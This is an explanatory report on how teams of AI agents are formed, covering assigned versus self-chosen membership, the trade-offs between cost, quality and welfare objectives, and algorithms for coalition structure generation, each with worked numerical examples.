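# How teams of AI agents are formed: assigned or self-chosen membership, and what the choice optimises

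## What is decided when a team is formed, and who decides it?

Team formation is the problem of deciding which agents will work together. An agent is a program, a robot or a person able to act on its own. Most of the research concerns software, and lately software built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The problem belongs mainly to multi-agent systems, a branch of computer science, but related problems appear in economics and organisational psychology. Methods differ in who picks the members and in what the choice aims for, such as the greatest total benefit, the best work or the lowest cost.

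In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of forming teams from the same pool of agents. Each task is a question about data whose answer lies in a few files within a large collection, which held 1,556 files in one of their tests. A main agent has to write a program that finds the right files and computes the answer. It can call on several file agents, each of which has studied its own cluster of files beforehand, and one agent that searches the web.

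In the first arrangement, the main agent acts as planner and assigns a subtask to a specific helper, which must carry it out whether or not it has the right files. For this to work well, the main agent needs accurate information about what each helper knows. In the second arrangement, the main agent posts its request on a shared board (a "blackboard", a design that goes back to speech-recognition software of around 1980) without addressing it to a particular helper. Each helper checks the request against its own files and decides whether to reply. In one example, three of eight helpers replied, and together their replies covered every file the question required.

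With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the volunteers averaged 28.5% across three benchmarks and the assigned helpers 24.0%. With Claude 4 Opus, the figures were 31.4% and 27.6%. Volunteering cost about 1.8 times as much per question. Salemi and colleagues credit the gain to self-selection. That is plausible, but some of the gain may come from having more agents look at the question, since a posted request reaches every helper at once and a named call reaches only the helper named. Assignment scored higher on some subjects. With Claude 4 Opus, it scored 44.1% on the legal questions, against 42.5% for volunteering.

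Some decisions remained central even though the helpers volunteered. An LLM first sorted the files into clusters, which fixed the pool of helpers, and the main agent writes each request and may ignore any reply. A system can also use a blackboard without letting agents volunteer. In the one described in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), a control unit, itself an LLM, reads the shared board and selects which agents act next.

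### Teams, coalitions and what they are worth

A team consists of at least two agents with a common goal. *The Composition and Formation of Effective Teams* (Andrejczuk, Berger and colleagues, 2016), a survey of work in computer science and organisational psychology, defines a task as a course of action to achieve a goal. Much of the surveyed work simplifies a task to a list of skills, and assumes a team can do the task if its members have every skill on the list between them.

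Game theorists use a wider term, "coalition", for any non-empty group of agents, including a single agent or the whole population (the grand coalition). According to *Coalition Structure Generation* (Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues, 2015), coalitions in multi-agent systems typically form for a purpose and dissolve when it lapses. Their members tend to coordinate with one another but not with outsiders, usually without a hierarchy.

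A partition, or coalition structure, divides all the agents into coalitions that do not overlap. With five agents, a1 to a5, one partition is {a1}, {a2, a3}, {a4, a5}. The value function v(C), also called the characteristic function, gives the total worth that coalition C can produce. The value of a partition is normally the sum of the values of its coalitions. This works only when a coalition's value depends on its own members alone. If teams can help or hinder one another, a coalition's value also depends on how the other agents are grouped, and finding the best partition becomes much harder.

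A small invented case shows the terms at work. R reads tables, W writes code and S searches the web. Alone, R and W are worth 2 each and S is worth 1. R and W together produce 7, R and S produce 4, and W and S produce 5. All three together produce 7, no more than R and W manage without S. Three agents can divide in five ways:

- everyone alone: 2 + 2 + 1 = 5
- R with W, S alone: 7 + 1 = 8
- R with S, W alone: 4 + 2 = 6
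- W with S, R alone: 5 + 2 = 7
- all three together: 7

A planner who wants the greatest total puts R with W. If the agents choose for themselves, and W prefers S to R while S ranks W first, then W and S pair up, R works alone and the total falls to 7. This outcome can't be predicted from the value function alone, because it records what teams produce but not whom the agents want to join.

The standard model of agents' preferences over which team to join is the hedonic game. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (2025), following work by Drèze and Greenberg from 1980, defines the game as a set of agents, each with a ranking of all the coalitions that include it. An agent's ranking does not depend on what happens in other coalitions.

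### Inside or outside the team

The technical terms for the two arrangements are exogenous and endogenous. In a survey circulated in 2016 and published in *The Knowledge Engineering Review* in 2018, Andrejczuk and colleagues call a method exogenous when "an algorithm external to the agents" determines who is in the team. They call it endogenous when the agents decide the membership themselves "in a distributed manner", which requires a way to negotiate and make decisions.

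Rahwan and colleagues drew this distinction for coalitions in 2015, before the survey. Either the agents arrive at a coalition structure endogenously, through their own bargaining procedure, or someone such as the system's designer sets it exogenously. Settling the structure is the first of three activities in their account. The other two are working out how the members of each coalition should coordinate, and dividing the reward among them.

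In their survey, Andrejczuk and colleagues follow organisational psychologists in calling the choice of members team *composition* and using team *formation* for a later stage, when the members learn to work together and settle their roles and internal organisation. They note that most computer scientists use "formation" to mean the choice of members, as this report does from here on.

Boyce-Jacino and Harrington (2022), in *Optimizing Team Staffing*, a review for the US Army Research Institute, cross the same division with another one, the kind of staffing job at hand. The result is a grid of six cells, here with the review's own examples:

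| Staffing job | Exogenous: someone outside decides | Endogenous: the individuals decide |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a member | Filling the place of someone promoted out of the squad | Individuals ranking the open positions they would like |
| Forming one team | Picking a team for a specific mission | Volunteering for a temporary team to complete an exercise |
| Forming several teams | Restructuring several teams after a reorganisation or deployment | Regrouping in the field when personnel or conditions change fast |

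A replacement for a departing member has to suit the people who remain, so one method in the review looks for a candidate with the same skills and similar ties to the rest of the team. Forming several teams at once involves a trade-off, because a strong member assigned to one team is unavailable to the others.

Boyce-Jacino and Harrington had soldiers in mind, and they excluded articles on teams made up only of AI agents because they wanted methods that accounted for human factors such as personality and social networks. Their list still includes some work on software agents, such as a study of agents that vote on moves in computer Go. Applying the grid to teams of LLM agents is therefore an extrapolation, though not a difficult one. The helpers that volunteer on the blackboard, for example, fit in the middle row, on the right.

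The top right cell is odd, however, because someone who ranks the open positions has stated a preference, but somebody else may still make the match.

### Three questions in one

"Who decides?" is at least three questions: who computes the result, whose preferences count, and who may refuse it. The answers can differ within one system, and when they do, "exogenous" and "endogenous" are unreliable labels.

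*Roles and Teams Hedonic Game* (Spradling, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2013) describes a hedonic game, designed with online games and student projects in mind, in which each agent scores every combination of a role for itself and a set of roles for the whole team. For example, a student might want to be a programmer in a team of two programmers, a designer and two writers, but a designer if the team has only one programmer. A central algorithm treats the scores as votes and selects the set of roles with the highest total. It gives each role in that set to the agent that scores it highest, removes those agents from the pool and repeats the process with the rest.

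Their example has four agents, two roles (A and B) and teams of two:

| Own role and team | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in team AA | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A in team AB | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B in team AB | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B in team BB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mixed team AB gets 7 votes for its A place and 9 for its B place, for a total of 16. AA and BB get 8 each, since both of their places carry the same 4 votes. The first team is therefore AB. Agent 2 takes role A with a score of 3. Agents 1, 3 and 4 tie for role B, and the algorithm picks one of them at random, say agent 1. The remaining agents, 3 and 4, also give most votes to the mixed team. One takes role A, scoring 2, and the other takes role B, scoring 3. The total is 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 11. No division scores higher, because three agents prefer role B in a mixed team and there are only two such places.

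An outside algorithm computed the result from the agents' preferences, and no agent could refuse it. Andrejczuk and colleagues classify this game as exogenous, while Boyce-Jacino and Harrington classify it as endogenous. Both choices are defensible, because Andrejczuk and colleagues define the terms in their survey by who runs the procedure, while Boyce-Jacino and Harrington seem to have gone by whose wishes the procedure serves in their Army review.

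The two works also describe a 2015 model by Chen and colleagues differently. The survey describes agents bidding for the subtasks they want and an algorithm giving each subtask to the best-qualified bidder, which makes the method exogenous. The Army review describes free agents deciding which team to join, and labels the method endogenous. The review also applies that label to a 2017 method by Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, even though an algorithm hires and fires the workers, who only set their fees.

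The labels "assigned" and "self-chosen" are least useful for describing whether agents can refuse a team. *Role Based Hedonic Games* (Spradling, 2015) distinguishes settings in which a central authority has full control from settings in which agents may reject what it proposes. The authority may want the greatest total benefit, but players of an online game neither know nor care about the total. Players who keep getting bad teams will switch to another game or stop playing. When agents can leave, the authority has to look for a stable partition, which is a division into teams that the agents don't want to leave. The weakest form of stability is individual rationality, which requires only that no agent would be better off alone.

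Control can also be split between the system and the team members. In League of Legends, an online battle game, the system assigns players to teams, and the players then decide the roles among themselves.

| Arrangement | Who computes the answer | Whose preferences or judgement count | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent calls helpers by name | Main agent | Main agent's | No helper |
| Main agent posts a request on a board | Each helper, for itself | Each helper's, then the main agent's | Helpers, by staying silent; the main agent, by ignoring replies |
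| Election over roles and teams | Central algorithm | All the agents' | Nobody |
| Bidding for subtasks | Central algorithm | Bidders', within the limits of their qualifications | Any agent, by not bidding |
| League of Legends | The system for teams, the players for roles | The players', at least over roles | Players, by quitting |

Classroom teams are another mixed case. *Mechanism Design for Team Formation* (2015) looks for a rule that uses students' ratings of one another to divide them into teams, for instance 25 students into six teams of four or five. The students' preferences count, but the rule decides the teams, so a student may gain by misreporting. As the Army review summarises it, *A Taxonomy of Team-Assembly Systems* (Gómez-Zará, DeChurch and Contractor, 2020) replaces the single dividing line with two scales for systems that help people find teammates, how much agency users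 have and how much they participate. These scales give four kinds of team: optimised, staffed, self-assembled and augmented.

An agent that belongs to the team and picks the other members can be called a recruiter. The main agent that calls its helpers by name is one example. It acts as a planner for the helpers but also works on the task itself. The survey counts some recruiters as endogenous, including "requesters" that run auctions to fill their teams.

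Most of the work that Andrejczuk and colleagues reviewed was exogenous, and most of that assumed detailed central knowledge of every agent. They thought endogenous methods were better suited to crowdsourcing, co-working and environments where teams keep forming and dissolving. Their review covers the literature of the mid-2010s, before teams of LLM agents, and was not meant to be complete. Exogenous approaches are also the majority in the Army review from a few years later, where 30 of the 42 approaches in the table are labelled exogenous, including all nine ready-made tools. That count is rough because the labels are applied loosely. Reclassifying the role-election game, the bidding model and the hire-and-fire algorithm would raise it to 33.

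## What can a team be chosen to optimise?

Whether an outside planner or the agents themselves pick the members, they need a way to tell a good team from a bad one. Andrejczuk and colleagues sort the computer-science literature by three aims: low overall cost, a high-quality result and high social welfare, which is the sum of benefits minus costs over everyone counted. These aims often conflict, so even a planner with perfect information about the agents and the task can choose a different team for each aim.

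### Three aims, three teams

Write c(T) for the cost of a team T, q(T) for its quality (here the probability that it completes the task) and w for what success is worth. The three problems are then:

- lowest cost: among the teams that have every skill the task needs, choose the one with the smallest c(T)
- highest quality: choose the team with the largest q(T)
- highest welfare: choose the team with the largest w × q(T) − c(T)

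*Finding a Team of Experts in Social Networks* (Lappas, Liu and Terzi) studies how to choose a team from people who know one another to varying degrees. The goal is the lowest communication cost among teams whose members together have the required skills. Without the skills requirement, an empty team would have the lowest cost.

Suppose a task needs coding and testing. Agent A codes at level 0.9, can't test and costs 3. Agent B codes at 0.5, tests at 0.6 and costs 2. Agent C tests at 0.9, can't code and costs 8. The team relies on its best member for each skill. Its probability of success is the product of the two skill levels, and success is worth 20.

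| Team | Quality | Cost | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| {B} | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 2 | 6.0 − 2 = 4.0 |
| {A, B} | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 5 | 10.8 − 5 = 5.8 |
| {B, C} | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 10 | 9.0 − 10 = −1.0 |
| {A, C} | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 11 | 16.2 − 11 = 5.2 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 13 | 16.2 − 13 = 3.2 |

The cheapest team is B alone, the best is A with C, and the welfare choice is A with B. (A alone and C alone always fail.)

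The welfare choice depends on w, the value of success. According to *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026), a test of how well AI agents forecast their own success and costs, the better and more expensive of two single agents is worth hiring when w times the gain in success probability exceeds the extra cost. The same rule works for teams. Adding A to B raises the probability by 0.24 and the cost by 3, so it is worthwhile when w is above 3 / 0.24 = 12.5. Replacing B with C then adds 0.27 for a further 6, which is worthwhile when w is above 6 / 0.27, or about 22.2. The welfare choice is therefore B alone when w is between about 6.7 and 12.5, A with B when it is between 12.5 and 22.2, and A with C when it is higher. Below about 6.7, the task is best left undone because even B costs more than the expected benefit.

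The quality formula is also a choice. Fradkin and Krishnan consider running two agents in parallel and using whichever output succeeds. If the agents have success probabilities p and p′ and fail independently, the pair succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − p′). If each skill in the example worked that way, all three agents would reach 0.95 × 0.96, or about 0.91. B would no longer be superfluous, and the best team would include all three agents.

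Minimising cost serves whoever bears the cost and considers the user only through the list of required skills. Maximising quality serves the user of the result but ignores the members' effort. Welfare counts both, so a payment from one side to the other doesn't change the total. If C's work really costs 8 but C charges 10, the buyer loses 2 and C gains 2, so welfare stays at 5.2. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) points out that payments also cancel out in auctions where a buyer hires a team, so the efficient choice is the team with the lowest true costs. Any eligible team will do the job in that setting, so minimising cost and maximising welfare lead to the same choice. The two aims lead to different choices when teams vary in quality, as they do here.

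### Combining cost and quality

Most planners have more than one aim. *Team Formation* (Stavrou, Adamidis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers from 2010 to 2020, at least eight of which used methods built for several objectives at once. There are three usual ways to handle multiple objectives.

The simplest is a weighted sum. Kargar, An and Zihayat, in *Efficient Bi-objective Team Formation in Social Networks*, look for a team that covers a project's skills while keeping down both fees and communication costs. They minimise

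(p − 1)(1 − λ) × fees + 2λ × communication cost

where p is the number of skills and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The factors p − 1 and 2 correct for the number of terms, since a team has p fees to add up but p(p − 1)/2 distances between pairs. An expert who supplies two skills collects the fee twice, so in this model B alone would cost 4.

Fees and distances come in different units, so Kargar and colleagues recommend first rescaling both to the same range. This rescaling can change which team wins. Suppose a planner gives equal weight to quality and cost in the coding example, and divides each cost by the highest one in the table, 13. A with B then scores 0.54 − 5/13 = 0.155 and narrowly beats B alone, at 0.146. If the planner first removes the team of three, which nobody would choose, the highest cost becomes 11, and B alone wins by 0.118 to 0.085. The "equal" weights value success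 at 13 units of cost in the first case and 11 in the second. Every weighted sum contains an exchange rate of this kind, and it's usually better to state it openly.

A second way is to turn one aim into a limit, by choosing the best team within a budget or the cheapest team above a quality floor. Limits are easy to explain, but a small change in a limit can have a large effect. Cutting the budget from 11 to 10 changes the best team from A and C to A and B, and lowers quality from 0.81 to 0.54. Raising a quality floor from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the cost from 5 to 11. A planner who seeks the best team within a budget also has no reason to spend less than the limit. If success is worth 13, a planner with 11 to spend still hires A and C, at an expected loss of 0.47, although A and B would yield an expected surplus of about 2.

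*BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) chooses the LLMs for a team within a budget. It ranks the models by their place on a public leaderboard and gives each tier a weight so large that one model from it outweighs any affordable collection of weaker ones. For example, a budget of 10 buys at most ten models that cost 1 each, so if each of those has weight 1, a stronger model gets weight 11. A second step picks the pattern in which the models work together, using a reward that combines weighted terms for success and savings but credits savings only in successful runs. Yang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of three existing systems at up to 86% lower cost. But a leaderboard rank is one number per model, so the selection step cannot identify two agents like A and C, which are useless alone but excellent together. This hardly mattered in the experiments, which had only two models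 to choose from.

The remaining option is to postpone the decision and remove only the dominated teams. One team dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The teams left are the undominated set, or Pareto front. In the example these are {B}, {A, B} and {A, C}, and somebody still has to choose among them. The front can contain teams that no weighted sum would select. If B tested at 0.4 instead of 0.6, {A, B} would have a quality of 0.36 and would still be undominated. But {B} would have higher welfare than {A, B} whenever success was worth less than 18.75, and {A, C} would whenever it was worth more than 13.3, so {A, B} would never have the highest welfare.

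For LLM teams, the Pareto front is usually an estimate. *MALBO* (Sabbatella, 2025), a master's thesis, assigns models to the roles in a research team. With M models and N roles, M^N teams are possible, and measuring how well any one of them performs requires an expensive run. A guided search of a small part of that space found mixed teams that matched the best performance at up to 65.8% lower cost than single-model teams. *AgentInit* (2025), a method for assembling LLM teams, can check every combination of ten candidates in about 8.5 seconds per task. A faster heuristic took about one second but found only 80% of the front.

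A Pareto front also leaves out anything that isn't on its axes. *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (2026) compares ways for LLMs to collaborate, rather than different memberships, on quality and dollars per run. A single attempt cost $0.08, a structured debate $0.15 and the highest-scoring set-up, an adversarial one, $0.43. A set-up with a rotating leader cost more, at $0.54, and scored slightly lower, so the adversarial set-up dominated it. But the rotating-leader set-up was the most consistent, and a buyer worried about a bad run might pay more for that.

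### Whose welfare?

"Cost" and "quality" at least suggest what a paper has measured. "Welfare" can mean several incompatible things.

Work on dividing agents into teams, such as the algorithms that Rahwan and colleagues survey, normally optimises the total value of the partition, so the result depends on what the value function includes. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which AI agents bid to answer a user's prompt. It defines welfare as the bidders' gains plus the auctioneer's revenue, which equals the winner's expected reward minus its costs. It assumes that users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them, so the users' own gain is always zero. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but a market that is efficient in this sense could still serve its users badly if their payments didn't reflect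 what they wanted.

Welfare can also mean the average share. When the number of agents is fixed, ranking partitions by the average or by the total gives the same order, and *On Maximizing Egalitarian Value in K-coalitional Hedonic Games* (2020) uses the average for that reason. When team size can vary, the order can change. If the surplus in the coding example is split equally among the members, B alone gets 4.0, A and B get 2.9 each, and A and C get 2.6 each. The cheapest team, B alone, then becomes the welfare choice.

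The same 2020 paper aims to maximise egalitarian welfare, the utility of the worst-off agent. In *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, Pagano and Schlenga (2026) propose Nash welfare, the geometric mean of all the agents' utilities, as a compromise between total utility and egalitarian welfare. One of their examples has four agents. Agent a values b's company at 4, but b values a's at 0. Similarly, c values d's company at 4, but d values c's at 0. Agents a and c value each other at 1, as do b and d. Agents a and d value each other at −10, as do b and c.

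| Division | Utilities of a, b, c, d | Sum | Worst-off | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, {c, d} | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| {a, c}, {b, d} | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A planner who maximises the sum picks the top row, where two agents get nothing. Pagano and Schlenga also object that agents can sway a sum by reporting higher scores. If b multiplies all its scores by six, the sum in the bottom row rises to 9 and b gets the partner it wanted. This doesn't work with Nash welfare, because it multiplies every division's score by the same factor. The drawback of Nash welfare is that a single zero makes the whole score zero, so any division that leaves one agent alone counts as worthless.

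Some papers use "social welfare" to mean plain accuracy. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) let six LLM agents decide whom to join when answering questions. In their model, a coalition's value is its skill coverage (the best member's level in each skill, averaged over the skills) minus a coordination cost that grows faster than team size, and each agent chooses by value per member. The "social welfare" in their results, however, is the share of questions answered correctly. Mixed teams of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 scored 0.81, against 0.68 to 0.76 for teams built on a single model. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that complementary skills outweigh coordination costs, but accuracy can't show that because it doesn't include those costs. In their own worked example, larger teams are worth less. A pair of agents is worth 0.21 and a team of three 0.07,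 while the same formula gives about 0.3 for each agent alone.

In the coding example, "the team with the highest welfare" could mean A with B (highest total value), B alone (highest average share) or A with C (highest accuracy). A claim that one method achieves more welfare than another means little unless readers know what was added up in each paper, and for whom.

### Sharing the work

None of these measures stops a planner from giving the same agents all the work. If the coding task comes up ten times, a planner who maximises total welfare sends A and B every time, for a total of 58, and C never works. Some methods therefore make a fair workload a separate aim. Andrejczuk and colleagues describe one, by Anagnostopoulos and co-authors, that assembles a skilled team for each task as it arrives while keeping the load even across agents.

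Fairness of this kind lowers the total. Suppose no agent may take on more than seven of the ten tasks. The best plan is then to send A with B four times, A with C three times and B alone three times, which lowers the total by 7.2, to 50.8. That loss may be worthwhile if A and B are people who would otherwise burn out or leave. If they are copies of a program, the cap may bring no benefit unless the copies share a limited resource. An even workload is also different from a fair reward, since an agent can be busy and well paid, or idle and unpaid.

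### Do motives belong only to welfare?

Andrejczuk and colleagues observe that models which minimise cost include what agents can do but not whether they want to do it, while models which maximise welfare include both. They call leaving out willingness a strong assumption, especially for teams that include people. Their observation seems a fair description of the work they reviewed, but the difference is not inherent in the objectives.

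Welfare models can leave out the agents' preferences. Finding the partition with the highest total value, for instance, requires only v(C), the value of each coalition C. Rahwan and colleagues say this problem is clearly relevant to cooperative agents but less clearly so to selfish ones. Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings make the same distinction in *Computational Coalition Formation*. Cooperative agents need only the best split into teams, whereas selfish agents also need a division of the gains that makes them willing to take part.

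Cost models can include motives. The hiring auctions mentioned earlier are designed for sellers who might exaggerate their costs or pose as several sellers at once, and one aim is to limit how much the buyer overpays. Andrejczuk and colleagues describe a crowdsourcing experiment in which only the top five teams or individuals were rewarded. In the best case, competition improved performance by 30% with no loss of quality, so the workers' self-interest helped keep costs down.

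Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to pay people whose effort is hard to observe, treats all the aims in one model. *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen, 2025) considers a payer who sees only the final result and gives each member a share of its value. To make working worthwhile, a member's share must equal the cost of its work divided by the value that work adds to the team. *Budget-Feasible Contracts* (2025) lists three goals for such a payer under a budget: expected reward, the payer's own profit, and welfare.

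Their share rule changes the coding example. In the team of A and C, the project fails if either one shirks, so each needs to be paid only its cost, and the payer keeps 16.2 − 11 = 5.2. In the team of A and B, if A shirks, B can still code at 0.5, so the expected value drops only from 10.8 to 6. A's work costs 3 and adds 4.8, so A needs a share of 3/4.8, or 62.5%, which is worth 6.75. B needs 2, which leaves the payer with 2.05. Welfare is still highest for A and B, at 5.8, but a payer maximising its own profit now hires A and C.

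| Aim | Members' motives left out | Members' motives included |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Kargar and colleagues | *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* |
| Quality | Yang and colleagues | *Budget-Feasible Contracts*, when maximising reward |
| Welfare | Rahwan and colleagues | Aharoni and colleagues |

Because every cell is filled, the link looks like a habit of the field. The habit is understandable, since adding up the members' benefits and costs already provides most of what is needed to ask what the members want. But whether motives matter depends on the agents and their owners, and they can matter for software too. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) describes an agent that privately chooses between a cheap, weaker model and an expensive, stronger one, and decides how much computation to spend, while the client sees only the quality of the output. A planner who hires such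 an agent to keep costs down has to consider its motives as much as one who wants to maximise welfare.

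## How does a planner divide agents into teams of greatest total value?

Suppose a planner knows the value v(C) of every possible coalition C and wants to divide the agents into coalitions with the largest total value. Computer scientists call this problem coalition structure generation. Standard applications include grouping delivery companies to share routes and grouping sensors to watch an area together.

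With three agents, a planner can simply try everything. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 are worth 6, 2 and 3 alone. Agents 1 and 2 together produce 10, 1 and 3 produce 8, 2 and 3 produce 6, and all three produce 12. The five partitions are worth:

- everyone alone: 6 + 2 + 3 = 11
- 1 with 2, 3 alone: 10 + 3 = 13
- 1 with 3, 2 alone: 8 + 2 = 10
- 2 with 3, 1 alone: 6 + 6 = 12
- all three together: 12

The best partition is {1, 2}, {3}, worth 13. (Whether the agents would stay in it is a separate question.)

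Checking every possible division into teams soon becomes infeasible as the number of agents grows. The number of ways to divide n agents into teams, called the nth Bell number, is 5 for three agents, 115,975 for ten and about 5 × 10^13 for twenty. A computer that checked a million divisions a second would need about 20 months for twenty agents and about 14,000 years for twenty-four.

### Why the problem is hard

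Sandholm and colleagues showed in 1999 that deciding whether some partition of the agents is worth at least q is NP-complete. A proposed partition is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one would also give a fast method for solving every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows of such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Rahwan and colleagues outline the proof in their survey. It starts from set packing, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a collection of sets contains q sets that don't overlap. The proof treats the elements of the sets as agents and gives a coalition a value of 1 if it is one of the sets in the collection and 0 otherwise. If q non-overlapping sets exist, making each one a team and putting any remaining agents in one more team gives a total value of at least q. Conversely, a partition worth at least q contains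 at least q teams from the collection, and teams in a partition never overlap. A fast method for finding the best partition would therefore also solve set packing quickly.

### Building up from small teams

The proof does not rule out methods far better than trying every possible division. Yeh published the first of these in 1986, a dynamic programme, which solves small cases first and reuses the answers in larger ones.

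Let f(C) be the most that the members of C can produce, however they divide. If they do best as a single team, f(C) is just v(C). Otherwise their best partition has at least two teams, and we can sort those teams into two groups. Each group must be the best way to divide its own members, because otherwise a better division could replace it and raise the total. Therefore

f(C) = the larger of v(C) and the highest f(C′) + f(C″)

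where C′ and C″ range over all the ways to split C in two. For the three agents, the calculation runs from top to bottom:

| Coalition | Kept together | Best split | f(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 6 | none | 6 |
| {2} | 2 | none | 2 |
| {3} | 3 | none | 3 |
| {1, 2} | 10 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 10 |
| {1, 3} | 8 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 9 |
| {2, 3} | 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 6 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 12 | {1, 2} and {3}: 10 + 3 = 13 | 13 |

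In the last row, the other two splits give 6 + 6 = 12 and 2 + 9 = 11. The planner recovers the partition by reading the table from the last row up. The full group splits into {1, 2} and {3}, and {1, 2} stays together.

The running time is of order 3^n because each split puts each of the n agents in the first part, the second part or outside the coalition. The order of the two parts doesn't matter and neither can be empty, so the exact number of splits is (3^n − 2^(n+1) + 1)/2. For three agents this is 6, one more than the number of partitions, so the method saves nothing. For ten agents it is 28,501, against 115,975 partitions. For twenty it is about 1.7 billion, against about 52 trillion.

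Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues point out in *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014, first published 2009) that a running time of about 3^n steps is modest compared with the size of the input. A full table of values has 2^n − 1 entries, and 3^n is roughly that number to the power of 1.58. The difficulty is the length of the table itself. The method also has to hold results for every coalition in memory, and it produces no answer until it finishes.

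Many of the splits are redundant. A planner can reach the partition {1}, {2}, {3} by splitting off any of the three agents first, so it needs to consider splitting only one of the three pairs, which reduces the total from six splits to four. A version called ODP uses this idea to avoid about two thirds of the operations, and Rahwan and colleagues report a proof that no version can test fewer splits and still be sure of finding the best partition.

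Their survey also describes a method whose theoretical running time is only of order 2^n. The method encodes information in numbers with hundreds or thousands of digits, and that figure ignores the time needed to multiply them. In practice, its running time grows roughly as 6^n. For 15 agents it would take several months, while ODP takes a hundredth of a second.

### What a partial search can guarantee

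A planner without time to find the best partition may settle for one whose value is provably within a known factor of the best. Sandholm and colleagues found that examining every partition into one or two teams is enough to guarantee this. If no coalition has a negative value, the best partition overall is worth at most n times the best of these. There are 2^(n−1) such partitions of n agents, since each of the 2^n ways to choose one team (including choosing nobody) gives the same partition as choosing the remaining agents.

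Let M be the value of the most valuable team. The search includes a partition that contains this team, either as the whole population or alongside a team of everybody else. Any other team is worth at least 0, so the search finds a total of at least M. With n agents, the best partition has at most n teams, each worth at most M, so its total is at most n × M. The search therefore finds at least 1/n of the best total.

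The search happens to find the best partition in the three-agent example, but it can do as badly as the guarantee allows. Suppose there are n agents, at least three, each worth 1 alone, and every larger team is worth 0. The search then finds a total of 1, while leaving everyone alone would give n. Searching fewer partitions would guarantee nothing, because it would miss at least one coalition, which could be worth more than all the others combined.

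More searching improves the guarantee slowly. In Rahwan and colleagues' figures for 24 agents, searching 8,388,609 partitions (those with one or two teams, plus everyone alone) guarantees only that the planner's answer is worth at least 8.3% of the best. Searching another 119 million raises this to about 16.7%, and a further 22 trillion raises it to 25%. The guarantee cannot exceed 50% until the search has covered every partition. It is this weak because it has to hold for every possible table of values, whereas a planner usually works with one particular table.

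### Searching by team sizes

The method in the 2009 paper uses the teams' actual values to rule out most partitions without examining them individually. It first groups the partitions by the sizes of their teams. Four agents, for example, can form one team of four, a team of three and a single, two pairs, a pair and two singles, or four singles. Twenty-four agents have only 1,575 of these size patterns.

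For each pattern, the planner adds up the highest value found among coalitions of each size. This sum is an upper bound on the value of any partition with that pattern. Adding up the average values instead gives the average value of all partitions with that pattern, so at least one of them must be worth at least that much. The planner can discard any pattern whose upper bound is below a total known to be achievable.

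In the three-agent example, the planner knows from the start that everyone together is worth 12 and everyone alone is worth 11. The remaining pattern is a pair and a single. Its ceiling is 10 + 6 = 16, so it might contain something better. Within the pattern, the planner uses branch and bound, which means that it fixes one team at a time and abandons any choice that can't lead to an improvement:

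- Agent 1 alone could give up to 6 + 10 = 16. The actual total, with {2, 3}, is 12.
- Agent 2 alone could give at most 2 + 10 = 12, which is no improvement, so the planner moves on.
- Agent 3 alone could give up to 3 + 10 = 13. The actual total, with {1, 2}, is 13.

With 27 agents, Rahwan and colleagues' method found the best partition about 570 times faster than the fastest earlier method. It also produces usable answers before it finishes, and on average it reached 90% of the best total after examining about 0.000002% of the partitions. These results come from randomly generated values, and the 27-agent comparison used a distribution that the researchers designed themselves after arguing that the usual ones were biased. With unfavourable values, the method can end up constructing every partition, which is much slower than the dynamic programme.

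### The fastest solvers

The leading exact solvers combine the two approaches, so that each can rule out partitions the other would otherwise have to check. In a 2015 survey, Rahwan and colleagues reported that the best of these solvers, ODP-IP, could divide 30 agents in seconds for various kinds of random values, but they thought it was unlikely to handle 40.

*Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) presents a solver called SMART, which saves time by splitting only teams of certain sizes. With four agents, for example, it doesn't need to split any team of three, because splitting the full group and then the pairs reaches every partition. SMART works out in advance which sizes to split for each number of agents. It divides these sizes between two processes that run in parallel, alongside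 a search by team sizes.

SMART was faster than ODP-IP and another leading solver, BOSS, on every kind of random value tested. Some of that advantage came from running several processes at once. In one test with 24 agents, SMART took about 91% less time than the ordinary ODP-IP, but 54% less than a parallel version.

*Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer solver, SEFAR, which chooses the number of processes as well as the sizes. The table gives worst-case times in seconds for SEFAR, SMART and two older dynamic programmes, IDP and ODP. The figure for SMART is the time its dynamic programme takes, which sets the limit when the search by team sizes doesn't help.

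| Agents | IDP | ODP | SMART | SEFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 21 | 15.9 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
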